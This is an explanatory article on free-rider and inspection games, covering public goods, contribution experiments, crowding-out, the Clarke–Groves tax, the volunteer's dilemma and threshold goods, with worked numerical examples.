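# Free-rider games and inspection games: how they model contribution to shared goods, monitoring and compliance

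## What do free-rider games and inspection games describe?

Free-rider games and inspection games model situations in which people would rather not do their part. Both come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In a free-rider game, every member of a group gains from a shared good, such as clean air or a flood barrier, but would rather leave the others to provide it. In an inspection game, one party gains by breaking a rule if nobody checks, and another can check, but checking takes time or money. Economists and political scientists use free-rider games to study taxation, trade unions, fisheries and pollution. Inspection games grew out of work on arms-control treaties in the 1960s, and analysts have since applied them to auditing, customs, ticket checks and traffic policing.

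The standard early example of free riding comes from the philosopher David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), in the section *Of the origin of government*. Hume argued that two neighbours who own a meadow in common can agree to drain it, because each easily knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if he drops out. He thought a thousand owners would fail, because it would be hard for them to agree on so complicated a scheme and harder still to carry it out, while "each seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expence". Hume's remedy was government. Magistrates have a direct interest in their subjects' prosperity, so they can get the ditches dug, along with the bridges, harbours and canals.

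The meadow problem would arise even without the weakness of character on which Hume put much of the blame, the habit of preferring what is near to what is remote. An owner with perfect foresight has just as good a reason not to dig if he sees that his choice won't affect whether the other 999 do.

The example for inspection games is a driver deciding whether to speed. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) compared this driver with someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella. Each could weigh the good outcome against the bad one using a probability, that of rain for the walker and that of police being nearby for the driver. But the probability of rain stays the same however many people go out, whereas the probability of meeting police depends on how drivers behave, because police have no reason to stay at the roadside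 if everybody keeps to the limit. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent like the weather, after the castaway who behaved as though he were alone until he found a footprint. The fallacy matters most in the analysis of penalties, where avoiding it led Tsebelis to a counterintuitive conclusion about heavier fines.

### The basic terms

A small example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates most of the vocabulary. Bob and Sally each value a local radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If both agree to pay, they split the cost. If only one agrees, that person pays all of it and the other listens for free. Bob's result comes first in each cell below.

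| | Sally pays | Sally does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| Bob does not pay | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

Bob and Sally are the *players*, the parties whose choices determine the outcome. A player can also be an organisation, like the police force in Tsebelis's case. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. If both pay, Bob's payoff is 25, the 100 he gains minus his half of the cost. A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Sally pays, Bob's best response is not to pay, because he then gets 100 instead of 25.

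A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best whatever the others do. Not paying is dominant for Bob because it also beats paying when Sally refuses (0 against −50), and the same holds for Sally. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Here it is the bottom right cell, where neither pays, and Bob would drop from 0 to −50 if he alone switched to paying. This game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player has a dominant strategy, but both end up worse off by following it than if both had done the opposite.

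An *efficient outcome* here is one with the largest total payoff, regardless of who bears the cost. The station is worth 200 to the two people together and costs 150, so the total payoff is 50 if the station exists and 0 if it does not. Three of the four cells are therefore efficient, including the two in which one person pays for everything. The cell where both pay has the further merit that each person does better there than in the equilibrium.

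Nobody in this game has any reason to act at random. In games where players do, they use a *mixed strategy*, choosing among actions with fixed probabilities. For example, a ticket inspector who rolls a die before each train and boards only on a six has an inspection rate of one in six. These rates can also describe a population. If one passenger in ten travels without a ticket, the violation rate is one in ten, whether the same people cheat every day or everyone cheats now and then.

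### Public goods and other kinds of good

Sally can listen without paying because the station in the example broadcasts an open analogue signal. Economists call a good *non-excludable* when it is hard to keep people from enjoying it, and *non-rivalrous* when one person's use does not diminish anyone else's. A public good has both properties. If Bob pays for a streetlight outside his house, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by it, and her doing so leaves him no less light. A good can have both properties, only one or neither, which gives four kinds of good.

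| | One person's use diminishes another's | One person's use does not diminish another's |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion is practicable | Private goods: food, clothes, flats | Club goods: a film in a cinema |
| Exclusion is not practicable | Common-pool goods: fish in the sea | Public goods: national defence, streetlights |

Free riding is easy to prevent with a club good such as a cinema, which can turn away people without tickets. A fishery has no such way to exclude people, and each boat's catch leaves less for the rest, so its users depend on one another's restraint. In Hume's meadow, the dryness of the ground is a public good among the owners, but the grass is a common-pool good, since one owner's cattle eat what another's would have eaten.

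The boundaries between types of goods change with technology and law. Radio was a public good as long as anyone with a set could tune in, but digital broadcasting has made it possible to exclude people who have not paid. Land counts as a private good more because courts will act against trespassers than because of fences, which people can climb. Tastes matter too, since a film in a cinema is non-rivalrous only for viewers who do not mind others blocking part of their view.

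The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), defined a public good only by whether people can feasibly be excluded from it, and always relative to a group. A parade is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route, but it looks like a private one for those who must buy a seat in the stands. Garrett Cullity argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* (2025) that free riding can occur even when people can be excluded. Tax-funded health care is excludable, and a bed that one patient occupies is not free for another, yet people still have a reason to dodge the taxes that pay for it. On Cullity's account, free riding needs only a good that a group produces together and members who believe they can receive it without having contributed.

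### Who moves, what they want and what they know

A free-rider game can have any number of players, from two neighbours to the population of a country. Each player decides whether to contribute to a shared good, or how much, knowing what a contribution costs and what it yields. In the basic version, all players decide at once, without seeing the others' choices. Each wants the good but also wants to keep the money, so each does best when everybody else pays and they do not.

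Cullity separates cases in which people contribute by giving up resources, such as volunteering for military service, from cases in which they contribute by holding back, such as limiting pollution. The second kind brings free-rider games close to inspection games. A driver who keeps to the speed limit, for example, both contributes to safer roads and complies with a rule that somebody may be checking.

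The inspection game normally has two players. Most of the literature calls them the inspector and the inspectee, while *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) calls them the Inspectorate and the Operator. The inspectee, who may be a passenger, a firm or a whole state, chooses whether to keep a rule or violate it, and the inspector chooses whether to check. The inspectee would like to violate unnoticed, but would rather comply than be caught. The inspector would like to find any violation that occurs and to save the cost of checking if there is none, but above all wants no violation to occur. Avenhaus and Krieger take their statement of this aim from the rules for nuclear safeguards, under which inspections are to deter "by the risk of early detection".

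In an inspection game, the inspectee knows whether it has broken the rule and tries to hide any violation. The inspector has too few resources to check everything and often works from samples, which can mislead. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies a version that runs over many periods, where the information gap is wider because the inspectee can count the inspector's visits, while the inspector learns of a violation only if it happens during one of them. The inspector therefore depends on the inspectee not knowing when the next visit will come.

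Avenhaus and Krieger use the term "inspection game" only for cases where someone acts strategically to break an agreement or a law and someone else tries to prevent it. This excludes a factory sampling light bulbs for defects, because the factory has no opponent. It also excludes a destroyer hunting a submarine. Although the submarine is an opponent, it breaks no rule by hiding.

### Failing together and outguessing each other

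Free riders have similar interests. Bob does not have to guess what Sally will do, since his best choice is the same either way, and he would gain nothing by keeping his own choice secret. Both are worse off when neither contributes than when both do, so both would vote for a rule that required both to contribute. This is why Hume could describe government as a service to the thousand owners as well as a constraint on them.

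The driver and the police have no such common programme. Tsebelis traces what happens if each side responds to the other in turn. If the police patrol, drivers slow down. The patrol is then a waste, so the police leave, drivers speed again, and the police return. For every pair of definite choices, one side would gain by switching, so none is a Nash equilibrium, and the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. Each side does better if the other cannot predict what it will do. An inspector who always came on Tuesdays, for example, would learn very little about compliance on other days.

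The players' interests are still not completely opposed. Some inspection models are *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, which makes them easier to solve. Von Stengel begins with such a model and then drops the assumption, because a detected violation can be worse for both sides than lawful conduct with no inspection. For example, if a state is caught diverting nuclear material, it faces penalties and the inspectors face a threat to the treaty. Both would have preferred compliance without inspection, but if the state could rely on the inspectors to stay away, it would no longer have a reason to comply.

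### Where the two games came from

The modern theory of public goods is usually dated to Paul Samuelson's 1954 article on what he called "collective consumption goods". The article was two and a half pages long (Pickhardt 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*). Samuelson defined these goods by non-rivalry and worked out the conditions for producing the best amount of them.

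In *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Desmarais-Tremblay finds the first clear English statement of the free-rider argument in a long footnote that the economist Richard Musgrave published in 1939. Musgrave reasoned that when many people pay for a public service, any one of them can pay less without noticeably reducing the supply or provoking reprisals, but if all of them do so, the service shrinks. Earlier writers on public finance had known of people who paid less in this way, but set them aside as a "pathological group". Musgrave did not think that people were always selfish, but assumed it for the sake of argument. James Buchanan brought the phrase "free rider" into public finance in 1964, and in 1969 Musgrave became the first to define public goods by both non-rivalry and non-excludability.

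The following year, Olson extended the argument beyond public finance. Many social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest will act on it, as a single person acts on a personal interest. Olson argued that this does not follow from self-interest, and that self-interested members of a large group will not act on their common interest unless they are coerced or offered a separate private reward. His most telling example was that no major state in modern history had supported itself through voluntary contributions, even with the help of patriotism, a shared language and an obvious need for law and order.

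Inspection games originated in the Cold War. In 1950, Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the American research organisation RAND, helped to found the study of cooperation problems when he and Merrill Flood formalised the two-person prisoner's dilemma. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered a treaty that allows an inspector to examine a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. Ordinary sampling theory assumes that nobody is manipulating the items. A treaty partner who wants to cheat can tamper with them so that the sample misses the violation, and the inspector has to choose the sample with that in mind.

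Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, added an asymmetry that still shapes the field. One player has promised to perform a duty, and the other may occasionally verify it. The inspector can announce in advance how often inspections will occur, but the other player cannot announce how often it plans to violate, because it has promised to comply. Later writers applied the same structure to other settings. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes a contest between a customs officer and a smuggler. *Inspection games*, a 2002 handbook survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, describes a special area of game theory with applications in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. Arms control also continued to supply problems. *Inspection games in arms control*, a 1996 article by Avenhaus and four colleagues,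 dates the latest phase of that work from 1985 and connects it with new treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and with perceived failures of nuclear safeguards in Iraq and North Korea.

### A free-rider problem is not itself a game

It is tempting to say that a free-rider problem just is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Cullity rejects this on two grounds.

One objection to modelling free-rider problems as many-person prisoner's dilemmas is that the dilemma is too narrow. In a prisoner's dilemma, not contributing is dominant, meaning each person does better by not contributing, however many others contribute. When millions of taxpayers support a police service, any one of them would do better to enjoy the protection without paying the tax, which is plainly a free-rider problem. But if there were no police, the same person might do well to join a local vigilante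 group, because one more member of a small band makes everyone in it a good deal safer. Contributing is sometimes the best response, so there is no dominant strategy and no prisoner's dilemma. Cullity proposes a looser account, in which free-rider problems tend to arise where each person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, where a person probably loses more by contributing than he gains, and where one person's decision has little effect on anyone else's.

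The other reason is that a game describes what perfectly rational and narrowly self-interested players would do, whereas a free-rider problem happens to actual people, who are neither. A situation can therefore have a free-rider problem even when the game that models it does not. Suppose a trade union offers members an insurance discount large enough that joining pays for itself. If many workers never open the letter about it or miscalculate the benefit, the union will still be short of members. Resentment can have a similar effect, when people do not contribute because they cannot bear to pay while others ride free.

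The game can also predict a problem that does not occur. Most people are somewhat reluctant to exploit their neighbours and care what those neighbours think of them. In a small group, where everyone can see who turned up to work, that may be enough to get the meadow drained, even though each owner, judged only by his hours of work and his hay, would have done better to stay at home.

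## Why is too little contributed to a shared good?

Hume's owners could only dig or stay at home, but taxpayers and donors can also give a little, so the standard model of free riding lets each person choose how much to contribute.

### The linear contribution game

Each of n people starts with an endowment of e tokens. Person i puts c_i of them into a common project and keeps the rest. Every token in the project then pays a tokens to each member of the group, including members who gave nothing. Person i therefore earns

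e − c_i + a × (sum of all contributions).

The number a is the *marginal per-capita return*, which is what each member receives when one member contributes one token. The game is a dilemma when a is below 1 and n × a is above 1. A member who contributes a token gets back only a, and so loses 1 − a however much the others give. Giving nothing is therefore a dominant strategy. But the n members together receive n × a from that token, which is more than 1, so the total payoff is largest when everybody gives everything.

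Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used groups of four and gave each member 20 tokens. Every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member, so contributing one left the giver 0.6 tokens worse off and gave the other three members 1.2 tokens in total.

| Who gives all 20 tokens | Earnings of each giver | Earnings of each non-giver |
|---|---|---|
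| All four | 32 | – |
| Three of the four | 24 | 44 |
| One of the four | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody | – | 20 |

All four would rather earn 32 than 20, yet the only Nash equilibrium is the bottom row, where nobody gives. In the second row, the three givers each earn 24, which is still more than 20. They have a good reason to put up with one free rider, but each of them could raise his own earnings to 36 by becoming another. People in laboratories usually give more than this theory predicts, at least at first.

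In another common form of the game, the experimenter multiplies the contributions by some factor and divides the result equally. With a factor of 1.6 and a group of four, each member again gets back 0.4 for every unit contributed. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (2026) extends this version to people whose contributions are unequally productive. The dilemma holds for anyone whose factor lies between 1 and n, the group size. Below 1, the group would get back less than the person contributed, and above n, the person's own share would exceed their contribution.

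### A good with diminishing returns

The linear game has an all-or-nothing answer because the hundredth token does as much good as the first. Most shared goods are different. The first metre of a flood barrier may save a town, whereas the tenth adds little. A simple way to model this is to suppose that each person's payoff is

x + b × ln G,

where x is what the person spends on private things, G is the total amount of the shared good, b measures how much the person cares about it and ln is the natural logarithm, which rises ever more slowly. An extra unit of the good is then worth b/G to each person. Suppose that it costs 1 to produce.

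Paul Samuelson's 1954 article gave the general condition for the efficient amount of a shared good, now known as the Samuelson condition. At that amount, the sum of everyone's values for one more unit equals the cost of that unit. We add the values because everyone enjoys the same unit, whereas we compare the cost of a loaf of bread only with its value to the person who eats it. In our example the condition is n × b/G = 1, which gives G = n × b.

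A person who decides alone compares the cost of giving one more unit, which is 1, with its value to him, b/G, and stops giving when they are equal, at G = b. If the others have already given b, he gives nothing. The group therefore gives b in total, one nth of the efficient amount. The table uses b = 10, and its last column gives the average loss per person, in money, compared with the efficient amount.

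| Group size | Amount from private giving | Efficient amount | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 36.2 |

In this model, the larger group provides the same amount as the smaller one but for many more people, so the shortfall grows.

The equilibrium fixes only the total, so one person might give all 10, or four might give 2.5 each. That changes if tastes differ even slightly. If b is 10 for one person and 9 for each of three others, the first gives 10. The others value the good almost as much but give nothing, because at G = 10 a further unit is worth only 0.9 to them.

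### Does a larger group do worse?

Olson's best-known claim is that the larger the group, the further it will fall short of providing the efficient amount of a shared good. He applied this to politics, arguing that in a democracy a small, tightly integrated minority will tend to get its way over a loosely connected majority because its members find it easier to act together.

The table above supports the claim about the shortfall. Olson also thought that a member of a large group has less reason to give because he receives a smaller fraction of the benefit, but whether this is true depends on the good. If people must divide the proceeds, each new member reduces everyone's share. A project that multiplies contributions by 1.6 returns 0.4 per token to each member of a group of four, but only 0.016 in a group of a hundred. If the good is non-rivalrous, like a flood siren, the return to each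 member stays the same as the group grows. The experiments in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* kept the return at 0.3 per token in groups of 10 and of 100. In both, a contributor loses 0.7 on each token, and the predicted contribution is zero. The large group has far more to gain from cooperating, but its members gain no more by free riding on any given total of contributions.

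Group size also matters less when one member has a great deal at stake. A landowner whose own fields would lose more in a flood than the whole barrier costs will build it, however many neighbours he has. The neighbours ride free, and the barrier will still probably be lower than the efficient height, because the landowner has no reason to count their losses.

Lighthouses are an example of Olson's remedy for large groups, a private reward for those who contribute. Any passing ship could use the light, but ships also need ports, and ports can refuse entry. In Britain, shipowners often paid for lighthouses through dues collected at ports, charged per ton for each voyage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a weakness of such arrangements with a shopping centre that offers free parking and recovers the cost through the prices in its shops. A rival can open next door without parking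 and charge less, while its customers park at the first centre. The private benefit therefore pays for the public one only as long as nobody else can sell the private benefit separately. The first centre could protect itself by buying the surrounding land beforehand.

### When transfers and taxes change nothing

In the logarithmic example, a person's income has no effect on his gift, because he spends anything extra on himself. In reality, the rich usually give more. Even so, within certain limits, a government leaves the total supply of a shared good unchanged if it moves money towards generous people, or if it taxes everybody and buys some of the good itself. The economist Peter Warr showed this for tax-financed provision in 1982 and for transfers of income in 1983. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, extended the result on transfers and worked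 out its limits.

Suppose that Ann has an income of 70 and Ben 50, and that the payoff of each is x × G, private spending multiplied by the amount of the shared good. Giving one more unit costs a person G and gains x, so each gives until x equals G. As the two private budgets and the shared good must add up to 120, all three come to 40. Ann gives 30 and Ben gives 10. (The efficient amount, by Samuelson's condition, is 60.)

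If 10 is moved from Ann to Ben, each has 60 and gives 20. The total given is still 40, and each spends the same amount on themselves as before.

Each giver in effect chooses the total amount of the good, out of a budget made up of their own income and the gifts of others. Suppose 10 is transferred from Ann to Ben, and Ben adds all of it to his gift. Ann's income is 10 lower and Ben's gift is 10 higher, so her budget is unchanged and she still prefers the same total. She therefore gives 10 less. Ben's income is 10 higher and Ann's gift is 10 lower, so he also prefers the same total and is willing to give the extra 10. The argument doesn't depend on the particular payoff formula, and Ann and Ben can have different tastes.

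Taxes work the same way. If the government takes 10 from each and spends the 20 on the good, Ben stops giving, Ann cuts her gift to 20, and the total is again 40. Economists call this *complete crowding-out* because each unit the government spends displaces one unit of private giving.

Transfers are neutral only among people who already give, and only if nobody loses more than he was giving. Ben gave 10, so a government can move 10 from him to Ann without effect. If it moves 20, their incomes are 30 and 90, Ben gives nothing, and Ann gives 45. Provision rises from 40 to 45 because the distribution became more unequal. *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, Andreoni and Kanbur's (2007) editorial for the paper's twentieth anniversary, lists the converse among its surprises, that making incomes more equal may reduce private provision.

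Whether the unequal outcome is better depends on how the payoffs are weighed. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley, 1996) discusses a theorem by Itaya, de Meza and Myles about two people with the same tastes, one of whom has just stopped giving. A further small transfer from the poorer to the richer then raises social welfare on most ways of adding up the two payoffs. Anyone who judges a society by its worst-off member would reject the transfer, and Ben has reason to agree, since his payoff drops from 1,600 to 1,350. With more people, even those who hand over money can gain. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019) describes a case in which two non-givers each pass 1 to a single giver. If the giver's larger contribution is worth more than 1 to each of them, all three gain. Neither non-giver would do this alone, so the transfers require a collective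 decision, which the group lacked to begin with.

Subsidies change the price of giving, but they can still fail to increase the supply of a shared good. University of Pisa's *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) considers a government that funds the subsidy from revenue it would otherwise spend on the good. Someone who gives one more unit gets part of it back, but the government then buys less of the good by the amount refunded, so the subsidy has no effect. By contrast, Bergstrom and Andreoni's *Do Government Subsidies Increase the Private Supply of Public Goods?* (1996) uses a general-equilibrium model to show that a higher subsidy rate always raises the supply if people want more of both private and public goods as they grow richer.

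### Why crowding-out is incomplete, and the warm glow

The neutrality result needs several other assumptions. Everyone must understand that a tax pays for the good and know enough about the others to predict their giving. Barbieri and Malueg found that if people have private information, a unit of government spending can displace less than, exactly or more than one unit of private giving. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality also fails when givers, such as countries, take account of how their gifts change the relative prices of private goods. Faias and colleagues report that with several shared goods, transfers remain neutral only among people linked by their giving. If Ann gives to a library, Cara to a park and Ben to both, Ben can offset a transfer from Ann to Cara by moving money from the park to the library.

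The model's most criticized assumption is that people care only about how much of the good there is and how much they have left to spend, not about who paid. My gift and yours are then perfect substitutes. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that under this assumption the fraction of people who give shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. Yet donations in the United States came to about 2% of national output when Ley was writing, and they do not come from a handful of the very rich. The model also predicts that government funding crowds out private giving dollar for dollar. Studies of American public radio, cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that a dollar of government money reduced private giving by only 12 to 19 cents.

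James Andreoni replied in articles from 1989 and 1990 that people also enjoy giving itself, a benefit he called a *warm glow*. A giver who feels it won't simply withdraw his gift when the government funds the good, because the government's money doesn't give him that enjoyment.

In the logarithmic example, suppose there are four people with b = 10, and each payoff includes an extra term 2 × ln g, where g is the person's own gift. Each person gives until 10/G + 2/g equals 1, where G is the total. Without government spending, each gives 4.5 and the total is 18. If the government taxes each person 1 and spends the 4 on the good, each gift falls to 4 and the total rises to 20. Private giving falls from 18 to 16, so crowding-out is one half. If the four had cared about the total but not about their own gifts, private giving would have started at 10 and fallen by the full 4.

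When people get a warm glow from giving, the effect of a transfer on the supply of the good also depends on who receives it. As Faias and colleagues summarise Andreoni's theorem, moving income from one person to another increases the supply if and only if the recipient is the more altruistic of the two, meaning that he cares more about the good and less about the act of giving. A purer altruist spends less of the extra income on his own consumption.

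The warm glow is a convincing explanation of why crowding-out is incomplete, but its strength can be set to fit almost any figure between none and all. We can use the figure of 12 to 19 cents to work out how strong the warm glow would have to be, but not to show that it is the cause. People who give because others do, or because they think it unfair not to, would also fail to withdraw their gifts one for one. Even with the warm glow, the four givers provide too little. They give 18, when 40 would be efficient even if we ignored the pleasure of giving.

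### Finding out what a good is worth

A government could pay for the good out of taxes instead of relying on voluntary giving. To choose the right amount, it would need to know the sum in Samuelson's condition, but only the people themselves know what the good is worth to them. Everyone gains by understating that value if taxes depend on what people report, while those who want the good gain by exaggerating it if taxes are the same for all.

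In 1971 Edward Clarke, a doctoral student, published a way around this problem in the journal *Public Choice*. *Tullock, Tideman, and the Origins of the Demand-Revealing Process* (Tideman 2013) recounts that the editor, Gordon Tullock, didn't understand the paper when he accepted it, but thought it was important if it was right. Theodore Groves developed a closely related scheme, and the result is usually called the Clarke–Groves tax.

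Suppose a project costs 30 and three neighbours, Dina, Emil and Femi, would share the cost equally. It is worth 25 to Dina, 6 to Emil and 4 to Femi. The total is 35, so building it is efficient, but Emil and Femi, a majority, would vote against it because each would pay 10 for something worth less to them. Under Clarke's rule, each person reports a value, and the group builds the project if the reported values add up to at least the cost. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the net loss that the change causes the others.

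| | Value | Share of cost | Net value | Tax | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 25 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Emil | 6 | 10 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Femi | 4 | 10 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Total | 35 | 30 | 5 | 10 | −5 |

The project goes ahead only because of Dina, since the net values of Emil and Femi add up to −10. She is therefore decisive and pays a tax of 10. Leaving out either Emil or Femi would not change the decision, so they pay no tax.

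Dina cannot reduce her tax by understating the project's value to her. The tax depends only on what the others report, so she pays 10 whether she reports 25 or 21. If she reports less than 20, the project fails and she loses her gain of 5. Emil could stop the project by claiming that it is worth nothing to him. But his report would then decide the outcome, so he would owe a tax of 9, the amount Dina and Femi would have gained between them. He would be worse off, because his loss from the project would have been only 4.

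UC Santa Barbara's *Lectures on Public Goods Mechanisms* proves that, in the general case, honest reporting is weakly dominant, meaning that no other report ever does better, whatever the others say. Each person's tax is the highest total reported value that the others could have reached without him, minus the total that they do reach. He can't influence the first number, so he does best when the decision maximises his own true value plus the others' reported values. The government maximises the sum of all reported values, which is the same sum if he reports truthfully.

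The proof covers only people who act alone. Suppose Emil and Femi together claim that the project would do each of them 6 worth of harm. Each then has a reported net value of −16, and either report alone outweighs Dina's 15. Neither report is decisive, so neither man pays a tax, and the project is rejected.

The group also cannot give Dina's tax of 10 back to the neighbours, because a refund that depended on the reports would give people a reason to distort them again. The lost tax is larger than the project's surplus of 5, so the three would have been better off in total with no project and no tax. The waste per person shrinks in larger groups. In an example from UC Santa Barbara, three friends who disagree about the size of a party lose 200 in taxes, or 67 each. With 21 hosts who have the same mix of tastes, the loss is 140, or about 7 each.

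Trials suggest that people can use the procedure but do not all like it. In *An experiment in the demand-revealing process* (Tideman, 1983), groups of 10 to 60 people found it somewhat time-consuming but otherwise not difficult. The procedure overturned the majority's choice in about a tenth of the decisions. Many users liked that it took account of how strongly people felt, while others were strongly opposed to giving up one person, one vote.

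Clarke's rule gives people a reason to report their values honestly, but someone still has to collect the money. Dina owes 20, and once the project exists she can enjoy it without paying. Emil and Femi each owe 10 for a project that their reported values counted against, so they would stay out of the scheme if they could. Someone must be able to make all three pay, which takes penalties and a way to find out who hasn't paid. Cullity's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as exchanging one free-rider problem for a more tolerable one, since the group now spends part of its resources on monitoring its members.

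## What changes when a few contributors are enough?

In the linear contribution game, a token returns 0.4 to its giver whatever the others do, so keeping it always pays better. But some shared goods are provided either in full or not at all. Suppose the power fails in a street, and the electricity company will send a crew as soon as one resident spends twenty minutes on the phone to report it. A resident who thinks a neighbour is already ringing does best to wait. One who thinks nobody else will ring does best to ring, because twenty minutes on the phone is better than an evening in the dark. Not contributing is therefore no longer a dominant strategy, because the best choice depends on whether a person's contribution is *decisive*, meaning that the group gets the good only if that person contributes.

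### One volunteer

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models the case where one contributor is enough. Each of n people decides whether to volunteer, without seeing what the others do. If at least one person volunteers, everybody receives a benefit B. Each volunteer loses C, which is smaller than B. A volunteer therefore gets B − C for certain, while someone who stays out gets B if anyone else volunteers and 0 if nobody does.

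The game has n equilibria in which exactly one person volunteers. If B is 8 and C is 2, the volunteer gets 6 and would get 0 by stopping, while each of the others gets 8 and would get 6 by volunteering too. These equilibria are efficient because only one person bears the cost, but they are unequal and work only if everyone knows who the volunteer is. A rota or a job title can settle that, for example if the caretaker always rings the electricity company. Strangers have no such arrangement, and each would prefer an equilibrium in which somebody else volunteers.

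With two players, this is the game of chicken, in which two drivers steer towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies chicken as a collective action problem but not a free-rider problem, whereas Diekmann described an incentive to free ride. Diekmann's usage seems reasonable, since a resident who lets a neighbour ring enjoys a good that the neighbour provided.

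If nothing distinguishes the players, the natural equilibrium to look at is one in which they all volunteer with the same probability. A player who chooses at random must expect the same payoff from each action, because otherwise he would simply take the better one. This is the *indifference condition*, and it does most of the work in inspection games too. Let q be the probability that a person stays out. The other n − 1 people all stay out with probability q^(n−1), so staying out pays B × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average. Volunteering pays B − C. The two are equal when

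q^(n−1) = C/B, which gives q = (C/B)^(1/(n−1)).

Nobody volunteers with probability q^n, which is (C/B)^(n/(n−1)). The table uses C/B = 1/4.

| Group size | Chance that a given person volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

As the group grows, each person volunteers less often and, more surprisingly, the group as a whole fails more often. This is because the indifference condition requires that, for each player, the chance that all the others stay out is exactly 1/4, however many others there are. If it were lower, he would never volunteer, and if it were higher, he always would. The group fails when all the others stay out and he does too, so its chance of failure is 1/4 multiplied by his own chance of staying out, which approaches 1 as the group grows.

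The group also earns less when each person decides at random whether to volunteer. Each person earns 6 on average, the same as by volunteering for certain. Five people therefore earn 30 in total, compared with 38 if everyone knows which one person will volunteer.

Diekmann linked the game to "diffusion of responsibility", the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané's phrase for the way people help less when others could help instead. Darley and Latané tested this in a 1968 experiment. As Kopányi-Peuker (2018) points out in *Yes, I'll do it*, each group contained only one real subject. The rest were assistants, one of whom faked a seizure. Although the experiment is often cited as evidence that crowds fail victims, it could measure only how often one person reported the emergency when others seemed to be present, not how often a real group would have left it unreported.

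### Goods that need several contributors

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, studied goods that need a fixed number of contributors, called the *threshold*. Suppose five households want to hire a pump to clear a flooded yard. Each can give 2 or nothing, three contributions cover the pump's price, and the pump is worth 8 to each household. Hiring an inspector can also require a threshold number of contributors.

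If exactly three households give, each of them is decisive and would lose 8 by withdrawing to save 2. The other two have no reason to add a gift that changes nothing. There are ten ways to pick the three, so there are ten efficient equilibria of this kind. But if nobody gives, a household that gave alone would lose 2 and still have a flooded yard, so nobody giving is also an equilibrium, though an inefficient one.

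A household can hold back for two reasons. It may fear that too few others will give and its money will be wasted, or it may hope that enough others will give without it. Only the second reason applies in the volunteer's dilemma, because a single contribution is always enough.

When the households cannot agree on who should pay, they may again all give with the same probability. Each is now indifferent between giving and not giving when the probability that exactly two of the other four give is C/B, or 1/4. This happens when each household gives with probability 0.29 or 0.71, and the group then gets its pump 14% or 86% of the time, respectively. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody gives, so there are three equilibria even when all the households behave alike.

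Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, proved that even the best of these equilibria gets worse as the group grows, if the threshold stays the same. In the pump example, the chance of success falls from 86% with five households to 66% with ten, and to about 49% in a very large group. The equilibrium can also disappear. If a gift costs 2.5 instead of 2, a household in a group of nine or more is never decisive often enough to justify giving, whatever probability the others use, so nobody gives unless the households can single out three givers. Nöldeke and Peña see their results as confirming Olson's view that larger groups do less to further their common interests.

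The evidence on thresholds mostly concerns the benefit and the cost. *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) cites Croson and Marks, who compared several experiments and found that people give more when the group's total benefit is large relative to the smallest total cost of reaching the threshold. In the pump example this ratio is 40 to 6. In Goeree and Holt's own model, the ratio is a rough guide to giving when it rises because the good is worth more or a gift costs less, but not always when it rises because the threshold is lower. In a group of ten, a moderately higher threshold can make each person more willing to give, since each gift is more likely to matter. The group may still fail more often because it needs more gifts, and in a 1983 experiment by van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, groups that needed more contributors did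 succeed less often.

### Giving the money back

One remedy is to refund contributions if too few people contribute. Palfrey and Rosenthal compared the game with and without a refund, and found that each mixed equilibrium without a refund has a corresponding equilibrium with one, in which the expected number of contributors is higher.

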